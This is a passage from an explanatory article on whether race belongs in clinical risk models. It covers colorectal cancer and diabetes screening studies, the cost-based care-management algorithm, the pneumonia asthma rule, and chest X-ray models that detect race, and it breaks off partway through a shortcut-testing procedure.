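Khor and colleagues tested the effect of race more directly, by fitting models with and without race to the same patients. The models predict whether colorectal cancer will return within three years of the start of follow-up. The researchers set the decision threshold at 5% because they judged that missing a recurrence does far more harm than an unnecessary test.

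| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrences missed, model without race | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Recurrences missed, model with race | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| False alarms, model without race | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| False alarms, model with race | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |
| Net benefit, model without race | 62.7% | 72.5% | 65.2% | 65.7% |
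| Net benefit, model with race | 60.4% | 70.9% | 66.2% | 67.5% |

False alarms here are the share of patients without a recurrence whose predicted risk is above 5%. Net benefit weighs the recurrences caught against the unnecessary tests and is given as a percentage of the best possible result.

Without race, the model was almost perfectly calibrated overall, but it missed recurrences about three or four times as often in minority patients as in white patients. It also underestimated the risk for the Black patients most likely to have a recurrence and overestimated it for those least likely to. Khor and colleagues conclude that simply leaving race out could lead to worse care for minorities.

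The case for adding race is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The overall share of recurrences missed barely changed, from 7.2% to 7.3%. Judging by the size of each group, the model with race missed about ten more recurrences among white patients and about nine fewer among everyone else, including five among Asian patients and only one among Black patients. Adding race mostly moved errors from one group to another, and it left Black and white patients slightly worse off as measured by net benefit.

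When the researchers gave the models more freedom to use race by fitting a separate equation for each group, the C statistic fell from 0.75 to 0.73, with bigger drops for minority patients than for white patients. There were only 490 Asian patients, and perhaps 60 of them had a recurrence, so an equation fitted to them alone will fit a good deal of random variation.

### When the records are worse for one group

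Race can also improve a prediction by showing how much to trust another input. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examines family history of colorectal cancer, which doctors use to decide who needs early or frequent screening. A patient may have no family history on record because no relative had the disease, because the doctor never asked, or because the patient didn't know.

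An invented example shows how the correction works. Groups A and B each have 1,000 people, of whom 100 have a close relative with colorectal cancer. Their risk of developing it is 4%, and everyone else's is 1%. Group A's records show the family history of all 100, but group B's show it for only 40.

| People with no family history on record | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 900 | 960 |
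| Number who do have an affected relative | 0 | 60 |
| Expected cancers | 9 | 11.4 |
| Actual risk | 1.00% | 1.19% |
| Predicted risk, model without group | 1.10% | 1.10% |
| Predicted risk, model with group | 1.00% | 1.19% |

A model that isn't given a person's group treats a blank record as equally strong evidence of low risk in both groups. It therefore underestimates the risk in group B, where some of the blanks are wrong. If the model is given the group, it can learn that a blank is weaker evidence of low risk in group B. The difference between the groups in this example comes entirely from the record-keeping.

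Zink and colleagues looked for this pattern in 77,836 adults, most of them recruited at community health centres in the southeastern United States. Black participants developed colorectal cancer more often than white participants, but fewer reported a family history of it (5.9% compared with 8.4%), and more did not know their family history. A reported family history multiplied the odds of developing the cancer within ten years by 1.74 among white participants but made no difference among Black participants (odds ratio 0.98).

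A model without race used a single value of 1.26 for everyone, which was too low for white participants and too high for Black ones. The researchers then added a term for being Black and another that let the effect of family history differ by race. The new model was better calibrated in both groups. It also raised the share of Black people among the half of participants at highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%, so in this case race adjustment would send more Black patients for screening. The overall C statistic rose only slightly, from 0.606 to 0.613.

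Missing family histories probably explain only part of this result. In the invented example, the records omit 60% of affected relatives in group B, yet a recorded history still predicts more than triple the risk there, because the people who have one really are at higher risk. Omissions alone would only weaken the signal, so for it to vanish, as it did among Black participants, some of the reported histories would also have to be wrong, or chance would have to play a part. The 95% confidence interval for Black participants runs from 0.72 to 1.29, so a modest effect is still possible. Zink and colleagues accept that other statistical effects may contribute, but their result held when they classified the "don't know" answers differently and when they accounted for income, education and insurance.

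*Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race* reports a similar pattern for advanced growths in the bowel. Family history helped predict these growths in patients of European descent but was dropped from the model for African Americans. Race added almost nothing to the model covering all patients, which suggests its main use may be in interpreting other inputs.

In *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity*, Zink told the Association of Health Care Journalists that she doesn't think the problem is limited to family history. Past diagnoses, for instance, are likely to be incomplete for anyone who has struggled to see a doctor. Better records would fix the cause of the problem. They would also help white patients with missing histories, whose records a race term treats as complete.

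### The argument for using everything the doctor knows

The economist Charles Manski has made the most general case for keeping race in risk scores. *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment* (Manski, 2021) concludes that "Race-free risk assessment would harm patients of all races." Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022) give the proof in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2023.

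Suppose a doctor has to choose between treatments A and B. The patient has characteristics x, such as age and test results, and belongs to racial group z. Write p(x) for the risk of illness among all patients with the same x, and p(x, z) for the risk among those who also share the patient's race. Each treatment has an expected benefit, U, that depends on the risk. The argument comes down to an inequality:

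average over z of max[U_A(p(x, z)), U_B(p(x, z))] ≥ max[U_A(p(x)), U_B(p(x))]

On the left, the doctor picks the better treatment for each racial group separately, while on the right the doctor picks one treatment for everyone with the same x. The left side can't be smaller, because a doctor who knows the patients' race can still treat them all alike. It is larger whenever the best treatment differs between groups. No group is worse off, since each gets the treatment that suits its own risk. The same reasoning applies to any characteristic that helps predict illness, however crude it is and whatever the reason it works.

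Manski and colleagues also derive the size of the improvement:

gain = share of patients whose treatment changes × average benefit to those patients

The proof assumes that the doctor knows the true risks, that the recorded outcome is the one that matters to the patient, and that one patient's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's. Real models have to estimate the risks from limited data, which is why adding race could lower the net benefit for two of the four groups in Khor and colleagues' study. If doctors underdiagnose a disease in one group, adding race can also lead the model to underestimate that group's risk. The inequality shows that knowing race can't hurt a doctor who uses it correctly, but it doesn't show that a given race-adjusted score helps patients.

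Manski and colleagues also consider the objection that racism causes many of the differences in risk. They add an earlier period to the model, in which society can spend money to prevent illness, for instance through cleaner air or better access to care. Such spending may well be worthwhile, but once a patient sees a doctor, the best treatment still depends on an accurate estimate of the patient's risk, whatever caused it.

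### How much the extra accuracy is worth

The most interesting reply is to accept the inequality and measure how big the gain is. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) did this for diabetes in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, using data from about 18,000 participants in a national health survey. They counted each person screened as a loss of 1 unit and each case found as a benefit of 70 units. Screening is then worthwhile if the person's risk is above 1/70, or about 1.4%, which is close to the 1.5% that current guidelines imply.

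A model based only on age and body mass index is badly calibrated by race. About 2% of the Asian Americans it rates at 1% risk have diabetes. At 1%, screening appears to be worth 70 × 0.01 − 1 = −0.3 units, so the doctor wouldn't recommend it. At the true risk of 2%, it is worth 70 × 0.02 − 1 = +0.4 units. If a unit is $100, the researchers' rough guess at the full cost of a screening test, leaving race out costs such a patient $40.

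Most patients aren't near the threshold, though. Someone whose risk rises from 6% to 9% when the model includes race should be screened either way. The table uses the formula from Manski and colleagues, and its middle column is calculated from the other two.

| | Recommendation changes | Average gain if it changes | Average gain across the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 16% | About $48 | $7.70 |
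| White | 7% | About $23 | $1.60 |
| Hispanic | 4% | About $1 | $0.05 |
| Black | 3% | About $1 | $0.04 |

The average gain for the whole population is $1.50 a person. Both parts of the formula are small because only people near the threshold get a different recommendation, and a wrong recommendation there does little harm, since the costs and benefits of screening are equal at the threshold. The same reasoning applies well beyond diabetes.

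Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, found the same pattern in three other diseases. Adding race left statin recommendations for heart disease unchanged for 98% of people, recommendations for drugs to prevent breast cancer unchanged for 97%, and recommendations for lung cancer scans unchanged for 95%. For heart disease, the added benefit was equivalent to correctly treating two more people in every 10,000 with no downside. A calculator without race already provided a benefit of 388 per 10,000 compared with treating nobody.

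A gain of two in 10,000 would still add up to 20,000 people in a population of 100 million, so whether it counts as small depends on what it has to outweigh. The estimate is also only an illustration, because it treats the race-specific risks as correct. For heart disease, those risks came from the Pooled Cohort Equations, which overestimate everyone's risk.

A study in Amsterdam shows that a change can look harmless when few people in the sample are near a threshold. Huisman, Vosters and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation*, put race-free kidney estimates into SCORE2, a European heart risk calculator, for participants in the HELIUS health survey. The average kidney estimate fell by 11 points in Ghanaian and African Surinamese participants, and the share of Ghanaians with an estimate below 60 rose from 1.4% to 2.9%. Yet the typical heart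 risk hardly changed, and Huisman and colleagues concluded that the old and new kidney equations were clinically interchangeable.

Mensah thinks that goes too far. The participants were 44 years old on average, and only 1.2% had a kidney estimate below 60 to begin with. A fall of about ten points makes no practical difference to someone at 85 but can be decisive for someone just above 60. The researchers also didn't follow the participants to see who had a heart attack, so they showed that the two versions put people in the same categories, but not that both versions predict equally well.

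Removing race can also change recommendations. In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) studied the urinary infection calculator from the 2020 catalogue, whose developers have since replaced race with the child's history of infections and the length of the fever. The new version changed the advice on whether to take urine by catheter for 34 of 112 Black children and 43 of 180 others, but the expected benefit to the children stayed almost the same. This supports the idea that changes near a threshold matter little, although the sample was small and the researchers measured benefit by what an insurer or patient would pay.

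### When treatment is scarce

The reply from Coots and colleagues depends on patients at the threshold having little to gain or lose, which is no longer true when resources are scarce. If a clinic has enough statins only for patients with a risk above 12%, a patient at 11% misses out on a drug that would clearly help.

Suppose the benefit of treating someone who would otherwise fall ill is 1 and the burden of treatment is 0.075 (matching the usual 7.5% threshold). A Black patient with a true risk of 9% and a race-neutral estimate of 7% then loses 0.09 − 0.075 = 0.015 by going untreated. Under rationing, a patient with a true risk of 13% and an estimate of 11% who goes untreated loses 0.055, nearly four times as much. Coots and colleagues estimate that including race under rationing would be worth about 80 per 10,000 to Black patients. Some of that gain would come from giving lower priority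 to white, Asian and Hispanic patients at lower risk.

*Predictably unequal* argues that much of the reluctance to use race comes from settings such as bail and loans, where everyone wants the same decision and including race makes some people less likely to get it. A patient deciding whether to take a statin wants the right answer, whichever it is, so using race seems less objectionable there. But Coots and colleagues find that race helps least in such decisions and most in rationing, where the moral objections are strongest.

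### Stigma, mistrust and crude categories

Jones and Cerdeña, two critics of race-based medicine, object to using race in risk scores even if it improves predictions. Jones argues in The EDU Ledger's *A New Paper Defends the Use of Race in Medicine* that doctors' use of race "provides a precedent for people to think that race is real", and that this encourages its use elsewhere in American life. Patients may also trust a doctor less if they learn that their race changed their score, and some may stay away.

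Manski answers that critics should show that these harms exceed the harm of less accurate care. That demand is fair, but it applies to both sides, and nobody has measured the harms well. The figures from Coots and colleagues at least show how large the harms would have to be. For diabetes screening, a loss of trust worth more than $1.50 a person would outweigh the average gain. The threshold is four cents for Black patients, who have the most reason to distrust a race term, and almost $8 for Asian patients, so a single policy may not suit every group.

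The breadth of the racial categories is another weakness. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* found that PREVENT generally overestimates risk for Asian adults as a whole, but its accuracy varied among the Asian groups in the study. Adding an "Asian" term that lowers the estimate could improve the average forecast but make it worse for Filipino and South Asian adults, who have some of the highest rates of heart disease. Finer categories would help only if each contained enough people, which was already a problem with the four broad groups in the colorectal cancer study.

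Manski and his co-author John Mullahy told The EDU Ledger that race is needed only temporarily, because better measures of people's genes and environments would eventually replace it. The blood test for cystatin C did roughly that for kidney function, but replacing race has been harder for diabetes. Coots and colleagues' race-neutral diabetes model remained badly calibrated by race even after they added family history, waist size, income, insurance and access to food.

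## Care need measured by cost, and asthma that looked protective

Manski proved that knowing a patient's race can't hurt a doctor who uses it correctly, but his proof assumes that the recorded outcome is the one that matters to the patient. That assumption failed in two well-known cases, even though the models predicted their targets well and didn't use race as an input. A commercial algorithm that picked patients for extra care was predicting their medical bills. Pneumonia models from the 1990s predicted who would die after the usual treatment, although doctors wanted to know who could safely stay at home.

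### Finding the sickest patients by their bills

Many American health systems run care management programmes for patients with complicated illnesses. These programmes are expensive because they offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments, so health systems use software to help decide who gets a place. By industry estimates from 2019, such software scored about 200 million people a year in the United States.

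Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used of these tools at a large academic hospital. They had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically put patients forward for its programme if they scored in the top 3%, and asked family doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

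The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and past costs, but not race. It predicted each patient's total medical cost in the following year. Cost seemed a reasonable target because insurers record it carefully, sicker people usually cost more, and the programmes exist partly to save money. The Society of Actuaries also compared ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

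But a patient's costs depend on how much care they get as well as how much they need. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific illnesses. Everyone in the study was insured, so lack of insurance can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, and that some Black patients trust doctors less or get worse treatment from them. A smaller share of the spending on Black patients went to surgery and specialists, and a larger share went to emergency visits and dialysis.

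*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* explains the fault by saying that Black patients typically have lower costs. At this hospital, they had higher costs on average, $8,442 compared with $7,540 for white patients, because they were sicker. Their costs were lower only than those of equally sick white patients, so comparing average costs by race would not have revealed the problem.

### Why testing against cost found nothing wrong

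In an invented example, a hospital spends $2,000 a year on each chronic condition in group A and $1,600 on each in group B. An algorithm predicts a cost of $8,000 for one patient from each group, and both predictions are exactly right. The two patients get the same score, although the patient from group A has four conditions and the patient from group B has five. A developer who compares predicted with actual costs will find no error in either group, and better cost predictions can't fix the disparity because these are already perfect.

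Obermeyer and colleagues ran the comparison both ways. Write R for the score, C for the following year's cost, H for the number of active chronic conditions and E for an average:

- the test on cost asks whether E[C | R, Black] = E[C | R, white]
- the test on health asks whether E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white]

Black and white patients given the same score by the algorithm went on to have similar costs, but the Black patients were clearly sicker. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they averaged $35,541 and $34,059. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and worse blood sugar than white patients with the same score.

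Testing against health can still miss errors if the developer looks only at the overall average. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, used synthetic records that the 2019 team had released to imitate the real ones. They converted the commercial score into a forecast of each patient's number of chronic conditions. The forecast averaged 1.35 conditions, close to the actual average of 1.36, but it was 0.78 conditions too low for the sickest third of the records and too high for the rest. That third contained 49% of the Black patients' records and 33% of the white patients', and within it the forecast fell further short for Black patients. So Black patients lost out partly because the score underrated very sick people of both races, and partly because it underrated very sick Black patients more than similar white patients.

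The cost target also created a gap between the sexes. When Modenesi and colleagues trained their own model on cost, it overestimated women's illness by 0.73 conditions more than men's. A model trained on illness had no such gap.

### What a different target changed

To estimate how many Black patients the algorithm had passed over, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, one at a time, until the next patients on each side were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

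The second figure is widely quoted, but it isn't a realistic forecast of what a better algorithm would do. The simulation relied on illnesses recorded in the year the algorithm was meant to predict. The simulation also gave the freed places only to Black patients, although the score had missed sick white patients too.

The researchers' other experiment is more informative. They trained three new models in the same way, without race as an input, and changed only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

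| Target | Share of all patients' costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the group. The new group accounted for less of the total cost but almost as much of the avoidable cost, which care management is best placed to reduce. A health system that cared only about saving money would probably have done better targeting avoidable cost than total cost, the industry's choice.

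The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the target to a mixture of health and cost, while keeping the same inputs, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The change was experimental, and the researchers hoped to include it in a later version.

Press reports identified the product as Impact Pro, from UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum. In October 2019 New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm wasn't racially discriminatory or stop using it, according to Government Technology. In a reply reported in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, the company welcomed the study's confirmation that the model was "highly predictive of cost", which was not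 in dispute. It added that the score was only one element in the decision, and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most.

In the hospital's records, 19.2% of the patients who entered the programme were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have made the figure 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%. Doctors' judgement therefore corrected only a small part of the error.

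### The rule that asthma lowers risk

In the mid-1990s an American research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project. Its most accurate model was a neural network, which reached a C statistic of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an equation with one weight for each input. A third method was less accurate than the network but produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

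The rule described the data correctly. Doctors knew that pneumonia was especially dangerous for people with asthma, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) points out in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide on admissions would have sent home the patients who most needed to stay.

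The neural network had learned from the same kind of data, so the researchers assumed it had picked up the same pattern. They could repair this in several ways, such as removing the asthma input or retraining the network without asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive treatment, and the network might then have counted pregnancy in favor of sending a woman home. The researchers set the network aside and used logistic regression instead. The logistic regression model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but as a negative weight that they could see and change.

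They gave up a lot of measured accuracy on that data set, though on another the network's lead was only about 0.02. But the patients in the data had all received the usual care, so a model scored better if it predicted that asthma patients would survive. If the network's lead came partly from patterns like this one, some of those predictions would have become errors once the network was used to decide who got that care.

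### Reading and repairing the model

By 2015 Caruana and colleagues could offer a model that was both accurate and readable. It adds up a separate contribution from each input:

log odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + … + a few terms for pairs of inputs

Each f is a curve fitted to the data, which a doctor can view as a graph. On 14,199 pneumonia patients, the model had a C statistic of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a popular opaque method. The model had 56 terms, few enough for an expert to inspect them all.

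The asthma graph again showed a lower risk, and so did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, since doctors may treat these patients earlier and more aggressively. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later conference talk, adds heart disease. The researchers' caution about the 1990s network now looks justified. According to the talk, the network had probably learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease too, but nobody knew because the readable rules hadn't included them.

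Doctors' earlier decisions also affect which test results are on record. The model gave a lower risk to patients with no result for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, presumably because doctors don't order it for people who look well. If doctors were slower to test one group, a missing result would distort the model's predictions in the same way as a missing family history of colorectal cancer.

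Finding a suspicious graph is easier than deciding what to replace it with. In an invented example, a patient's risk is 10% before the model considers asthma. An asthma term of −0.3 lowers the risk to 7.6%. Deleting the term returns the risk to 10%, and changing the term to +0.3 raises it to 13%. An expert can be confident that the term should be positive but can't estimate its size from the records, because hardly any asthma patients went without intensive treatment. Caruana notes that collecting the missing data would be unethical.

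A readable model can also be too large to review in full. The same paper includes a model with more than 4,000 terms that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Caruana and colleagues examined its predictions for three patients rather than trying to go through the whole model.

### Bad features and bad targets

A feature is bad if it predicts the right outcome for a reason that won't hold when doctors use the model. The bias checklist describes a stroke model whose features included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. None of these has much to do with strokes, but all are more common in the records of people who see doctors often. Developers can remove such features and still have a model trained to predict the right outcome.

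A model has a bad target if it forecasts something other than what its users need to know. Every input then gets a weight suited to the wrong task, and removing inputs only makes the model worse at that task. The care-management algorithm had mostly sensible inputs but a bad target, and the same kinds of input predicted illness well once researchers changed the target. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, concludes that "the label was the problem", using a common term for the target.

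Doctors need to know about asthma, though people often describe it as a bad feature, and a model that ignored it would rate patients with asthma as average risk. The model's target is again mismatched with the decision. The records show the risk of death after the treatment doctors chose, while an admission decision depends on the risk of death if the patient goes home. An insurer forecasting deaths under usual care would want the risk after treatment, and Caruana (2022) accordingly calls the unrepaired model good for insurers but in need of repair before it can guide treatment.

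Removing race would not have fixed either model. The care-management algorithm already excluded it, and it isn't among the 46 inputs that Caruana and colleagues list for the pneumonia model. Race affected the care-management scores through the target, which was cost. Adding race to that algorithm would hardly have helped, because Black and white patients with the same score already had nearly the same costs.

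Kusner and Loftus (2020) argue in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* that most data carry some trace of unequal treatment. Developers who rely on deleting suspect inputs must therefore either delete almost everything or keep biased data. Deleting asthma can also fail, because when the model is retrained, wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are also inputs, can take over part of asthma's effect.

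### Cost, visits and diagnoses as targets today

The 2019 study is now a standard example in teaching, but the practice it criticised continues. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, a 2026 review, reports that researchers still often use spending or the number of medical visits as a proxy for health. Outsiders can rarely find out which commercial products do so, because vendors keep the details private.

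Hospital readmission is a common target of this kind. American hospitals pay a penalty if too many patients return within 30 days, so they have good reason to predict readmissions. But readmission is an incomplete measure of health, because a patient who dies at home or can't get back to the hospital counts as a success. The strongest predictors in the 2015 readmission model were counts of recent visits, so the model would also tend to give a low risk to a sick person who had rarely managed to see a doctor.

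Even a target that measures benefit can reflect inequality. Some lung cancer models recommend scans based on how many years of life screening is likely to add. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) report the concern in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* that such models may favour groups with longer life expectancy. Black Americans have a lower life expectancy on average, which researchers attribute to income, place and other social conditions. A model could therefore rate screening as less valuable for a Black patient than for a white patient with the same cancer risk.

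Diagnoses measure health more directly than bills do, but *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that poor care and barriers to access leave some disease unrecorded. The count of chronic conditions, the better target in the 2019 study, has the same problem. If doctors had missed more illness in Black patients, the true gap in health at the same score was wider than 26.3%. In the synthetic data, the commercial score overestimated illness most for patients who had no routine laboratory tests but above-average past costs, predicting 0.92 conditions where the records showed 0.20. Some of these patients may have been healthy, and others may have had conditions that nobody had tested for.

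Researchers can compare targets before anyone uses a model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) measures how readily a model can learn from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, Black and white patients differed significantly on this measure when the target was cost, but not when it was chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, they differed whatever the target. Such checks don't yet seem to be routine. Okwei (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity*, cites a review of 84 studies of surgical decision-support tools, only five of which reported any analysis of equity.

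These comparisons need a second, better record of health, and sometimes there isn't one. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines models that predict heart attacks and related emergencies from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. A firm diagnosis exists only for patients whom doctors chose to test further, and doctors base that choice partly on things the recording doesn't show. Of two patients with identical recordings, a doctor might test the one who looks pale and send the other home. If the patient sent home was having a heart attack, the records won't show it, so developers can't train a model on that case or count it as an error.

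## Medical-image models that can detect race

Doctors could find the asthma term in the pneumonia model because every input had a name. The inputs from a chest X-ray are unlabeled grey pixels. Models can detect a patient's race from them, which seemed unlikely because many radiologists believe that telling race from an X-ray is almost impossible.

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues used about 680,000 chest X-rays from three American hospitals to train standard neural networks to predict each patient's self-reported race. The networks predicted race almost perfectly, and they stayed accurate on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied none of the training images. Results for other kinds of scan were weaker but still high.

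| Scan | AUC for Black patients, same source as the training images | AUC for Black patients, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.98–0.99 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest CT | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Neck X-ray | 0.91 | Not tested |
| Mammogram | 0.81 | Not tested |

The AUC (the C statistic) here treats being Black as the outcome.

In 2025, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared how well a model and three radiologists could predict patients' sex, age and race from X-rays. The radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience of chest imaging, judged 480 X-rays. The model was a foundation model, which learns from a large set of images before developers adapt it to particular tasks. Its internal features predicted these attributes better than the radiologists did.

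Heart ultrasound seems to be an exception. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that networks could predict age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos, but predicted race less accurately, especially at another institution. The networks seemed to be predicting race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

### Explanations that failed

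Racial groups differ on average in build, bone density and rates of illness, and a network might infer race from any of these. Gichoya and colleagues tried to predict race from these factors without using the image.

| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | 0.64–0.65 |

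None of these came close to the networks' performance on the images. The researchers also tried removing possible clues from the X-rays. Because dense bone shows up bright, they dimmed the brightest pixels and retrained the networks, which still reached AUCs of 0.94 to 0.96 for Black patients, although some trace of bone may have remained. On X-rays that showed no disease, the AUC for Black patients was 0.95. Networks trained on images from a single machine or a single hospital also did well, which is evidence against differences in equipment as the explanation.

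Disease is harder to rule out entirely. A network trained on data in which every group had the same mix of diseases reached only 0.75. The drop might mean that disease contributes to the signal, or only that balancing the groups left fewer training images.

Degrading the images did surprisingly little to stop the networks from predicting race. The AUC stayed above 0.95 on X-rays shrunk to 160 by 160 pixels, and the networks beat chance even at 4 by 4 pixels. Random noise lowered the AUC to 0.74–0.80, and blurring lowered it to 0.64–0.72. In another test, the researchers filtered out the large shapes and kept only fine texture. The radiologists on the team could not tell that the resulting images were X-rays, but networks trained on them still predicted race well.

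An earlier draft of the study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), has more detail on where the signal lies. The researchers divided each X-ray into nine squares. Blacking out any one square left the AUC for identifying white patients at 0.90 or 0.91. Keeping only one square from the top row still gave 0.87 or 0.88, though keeping only the middle square of the bottom row gave 0.60. The signal is spread over most of the image, and the researchers could not identify it.

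### Detecting race and using it

These networks predicted race because the researchers trained them to. If a network is trained to find pneumonia instead, the fact that race is detectable in its images doesn't show that race affects its diagnoses. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that their study established no new disparities. But they write that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different groups, which goes further than their experiments support.

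They had some reason for the suspicion, because diagnostic models do make more errors for some groups of patients than for others. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested models on three large collections of chest X-rays and a fourth that combined several sources. The models were more likely to miss disease in patients who were Black, Hispanic, female, young or insured by Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes.

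A model that used race could produce this pattern, but so could differences between the groups in age or disease rates, or labels that were less accurate for some groups, which would be another case of a wrong target. A radiologist who reviews the same X-ray is unlikely to determine which explanation is right, because they can't see the racial signal and wouldn't notice if it had caused an error.

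### Predicting race from a model's internal features

A diagnostic network turns each X-ray into a list of numbers, called features (1,024 of them in one common design). A final layer then computes a score for each disease as a weighted sum of these features. A researcher can test whether the features contain information about race by freezing the rest of the network and replacing the final layer with a new one trained to predict race from the same features.

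Banerjee and colleagues added a new layer to a disease-detection network, and it identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. They took this as a sign that networks learn racial cues while being trained to detect disease and are likely to use them in diagnosis.

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test on X-rays from Stanford and added three networks for comparison.

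| What the network had learned before the race test | AUC, white | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, from all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, from white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| To recognise everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The photograph network had never been trained on medical images, so it can't have learned to detect race in X-rays. Its features nevertheless predicted race about as well as those of the disease networks, and even random weights preserved some of the signal. Evidently, the new final layer learned to predict race from general image features.

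A model can encode race without using it to predict disease. Suppose a network reduces each X-ray to two numbers, *a* and *b*, and its disease score is *a* + *b*. Anna has *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, Beth has *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, and both score 4. If *a* is larger than *b* in all patients of Anna's race and smaller in all patients of Beth's, then the sign of *a* − *b* predicts race perfectly, and a new final layer trained on these numbers would quickly learn to predict race.

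If the new layer fails to predict race, the model's original final layer is unlikely to use information about race, because a similar layer couldn't find any. Success is only weak evidence that the original layer does use this information. Glocker and colleagues compare the method to a diagnostic test that catches every case but has an unknown rate of false alarms.

Glocker and colleagues also looked for other causes of the unequal errors. Their model wrongly classified as normal 23% of the abnormal X-rays of Black patients and 20% of those of white patients. This gap disappeared when they resampled the test images so that the groups matched in age and rates of disease. Even after resampling, the model detected fluid around the lungs in 72% of cases in Black patients and 78% in white patients. They found no strong evidence that the model used race, but they warn that their methods could miss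 a weak link.

### Varying how much race a model encodes

A stronger test changes the amount of racial information in the features and measures what happens to the errors. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, developed such a method. A shortcut is a signal that predicts in the training data without being the medical sign the model is supposed to use. One of the models they tested looks for an enlarged heart in the X-rays of Black and white patients. The procedure has seven steps:

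1. Choose a measure of unequal error. Brown and colleagues used the differences between Black and white patients in the rates of correct detections and false alarms.
2. Give the network two final layers that share the same features, one to predict an enlarged heart and the other to predict race.
3. Set how the race layer influences the features during training. A positive setting makes the network keep more information about race, a negative setting makes it discard some, and zero gives an ordinary diagnostic model.
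4. Train five networks at each of 25 settings, or 125 in all.
5. Freeze each network and train a new layer to predict race from its features. The AUC of this layer measures how much race the network encodes. If it hardly varies between settings, the test can't work.
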